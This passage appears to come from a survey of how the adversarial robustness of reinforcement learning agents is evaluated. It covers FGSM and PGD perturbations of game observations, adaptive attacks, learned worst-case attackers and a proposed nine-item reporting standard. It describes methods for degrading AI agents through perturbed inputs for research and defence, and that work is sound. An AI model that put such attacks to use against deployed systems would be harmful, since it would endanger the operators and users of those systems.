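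The published benchmark contains only the lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task whose input has 25 numbers, so it includes no Atari games. Mohan and colleagues tested six agents at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 40 episodes for each of three seeds. They count 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, which requires eight defence settings, including "no defence", but their description of the experiment lists seven.

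The main measure in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the agent without an attack. A value of 1 means no loss. The lunar-lander agent trained with PPO scored 1.43 under PGD, as if the attack had improved its play by 43 per cent. Mohan and colleagues warn that this score doesn't show robustness, because the agent was weak to begin with and small perturbations sometimes helped it by accident. This is the same problem as in Freeway, and it occurs here even though the benchmark was built to standardise such measures.

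Fixed defaults also rest on assumptions. For the lander's DQN, the measure fell to 0.79 under FGSM but only to 0.85 under PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step was enough to cross the agent's decision boundaries. PGD's steps may also have been too short to use the full budget. The lander agent trained with SAC, another method for continuous actions, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.97 under FGSM and 0.59 under PGD.

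Moving the benchmark to Atari would require choosing a scale for pixel values. On unscaled frames from Stable-Baselines3, the largest budget in the published sweep, 0.05, would allow a change of only a twentieth of a grey level.

### One fixed protocol or attacks adapted to each defence?

If every paper ran the same attack on the same games, agents could be compared, because a difference in returns would come from the agents or from chance. A fixed protocol also takes few resources to run and leaves authors little room to choose an attack that suits their defence. The doubts about the scores reprinted in 2020 would not have arisen under a shared protocol.

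A defence can beat one attack without being robust. The bound-trained RoadRunner agent lost nothing to 30-step PGD but most of its score to single steps from random starts, and it would still top a ranking based on PGD alone. Image classification has a long record of such defences. Oikarinen and colleagues cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one.

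An agent can also overfit to a fixed attacker during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe a simulated walking robot that trained against a learned attacker. It earned high rewards under attack but hopped on one leg, which they interpret as a possible sign of overfitting to that attacker.

In principle, the best adapted attack is itself a reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the victim's loss. Liang and colleagues point out that training one takes many extra games and can be harder than training the victim, especially on Atari, where the input is an image. They instead train a network to estimate the lowest return an attacker could force. Its value for taking action a in state s is

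reward + γ × (lowest such value in the next state among the actions an attacker could cause there),

where γ is the discount factor. As in the greedy worst-case reward, bounds on the victim's network supply the list of possible actions. Because the estimate looks ahead, it can account for a harmless-looking mistake that leads to disaster later. But it comes from a trained network, so it can be wrong, and it doesn't replace an actual attack.

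The result of an adapted attack depends on the attacker's effort and skill. Researchers who attack their own defence have little reason to try as hard as a rival would, so a higher return may only mean that the attacker gave up sooner. Two such returns can't reliably rank two agents, although each is still valid evidence of how badly its agent can do.

A fixed set of attacks, including at least one that needs no gradients, is the right basis for claiming that one agent did better than another in a given test. A claim that an agent is robust also needs attacks designed to break it, and should rest on the lowest return. Publishing the weights matters more than either approach, because others can then run attacks that the original paper missed. Wu and Vorobeychik found the failure of RADIAL-DQN on Pong at 5/255 this way.

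### A reporting standard

Nine items would remove most of the ambiguities described here.

1. **Budget.** Give the norm, the size in grey levels, and whether it covers one frame or the whole stack. Fischer and colleagues' attacker could change four times as many values as Zhang and colleagues' at nearly the same epsilon.
2. **Attack.** Give the number of steps, their size on the same scale as the budget, the starting point and the loss. Without these, nobody can say why RADIAL-DQN fell from 21.0 to −17.7.
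3. **Each attack's return.** Print them all as well as the lowest. A single minimum of 582 on Bank Heist doesn't identify the attack responsible.
4. **Reference scores.** Give the clean return, the lowest possible score and the best score from repeating one action. Otherwise a Freeway agent that ignores the screen can seem robust.
5. **Game settings.** Give the frame skip, the probability of sticky actions, the random starts and the rule that ends an episode. Fischer and colleagues' episodes on Bank Heist may have covered single levels.
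6. **Spread.** Give the number of episodes and say whether the figure after ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. The same agent had 8,060 in one paper and 1,753 in another.
7. **Training runs.** Say how many there were and how the authors chose the agent they tested. One method's Pong score was 18.0 or 9.9 depending on whether the best or the median run counted.
8. **Reprinted scores.** Repeat the original attack settings next to them, as Zhang and colleagues did for the four-step attack.
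9. **Weights and code.** Release both. The empty cells for Fischer and colleagues' agent at 3/255 and 5/255 are there because later researchers had nothing to test.
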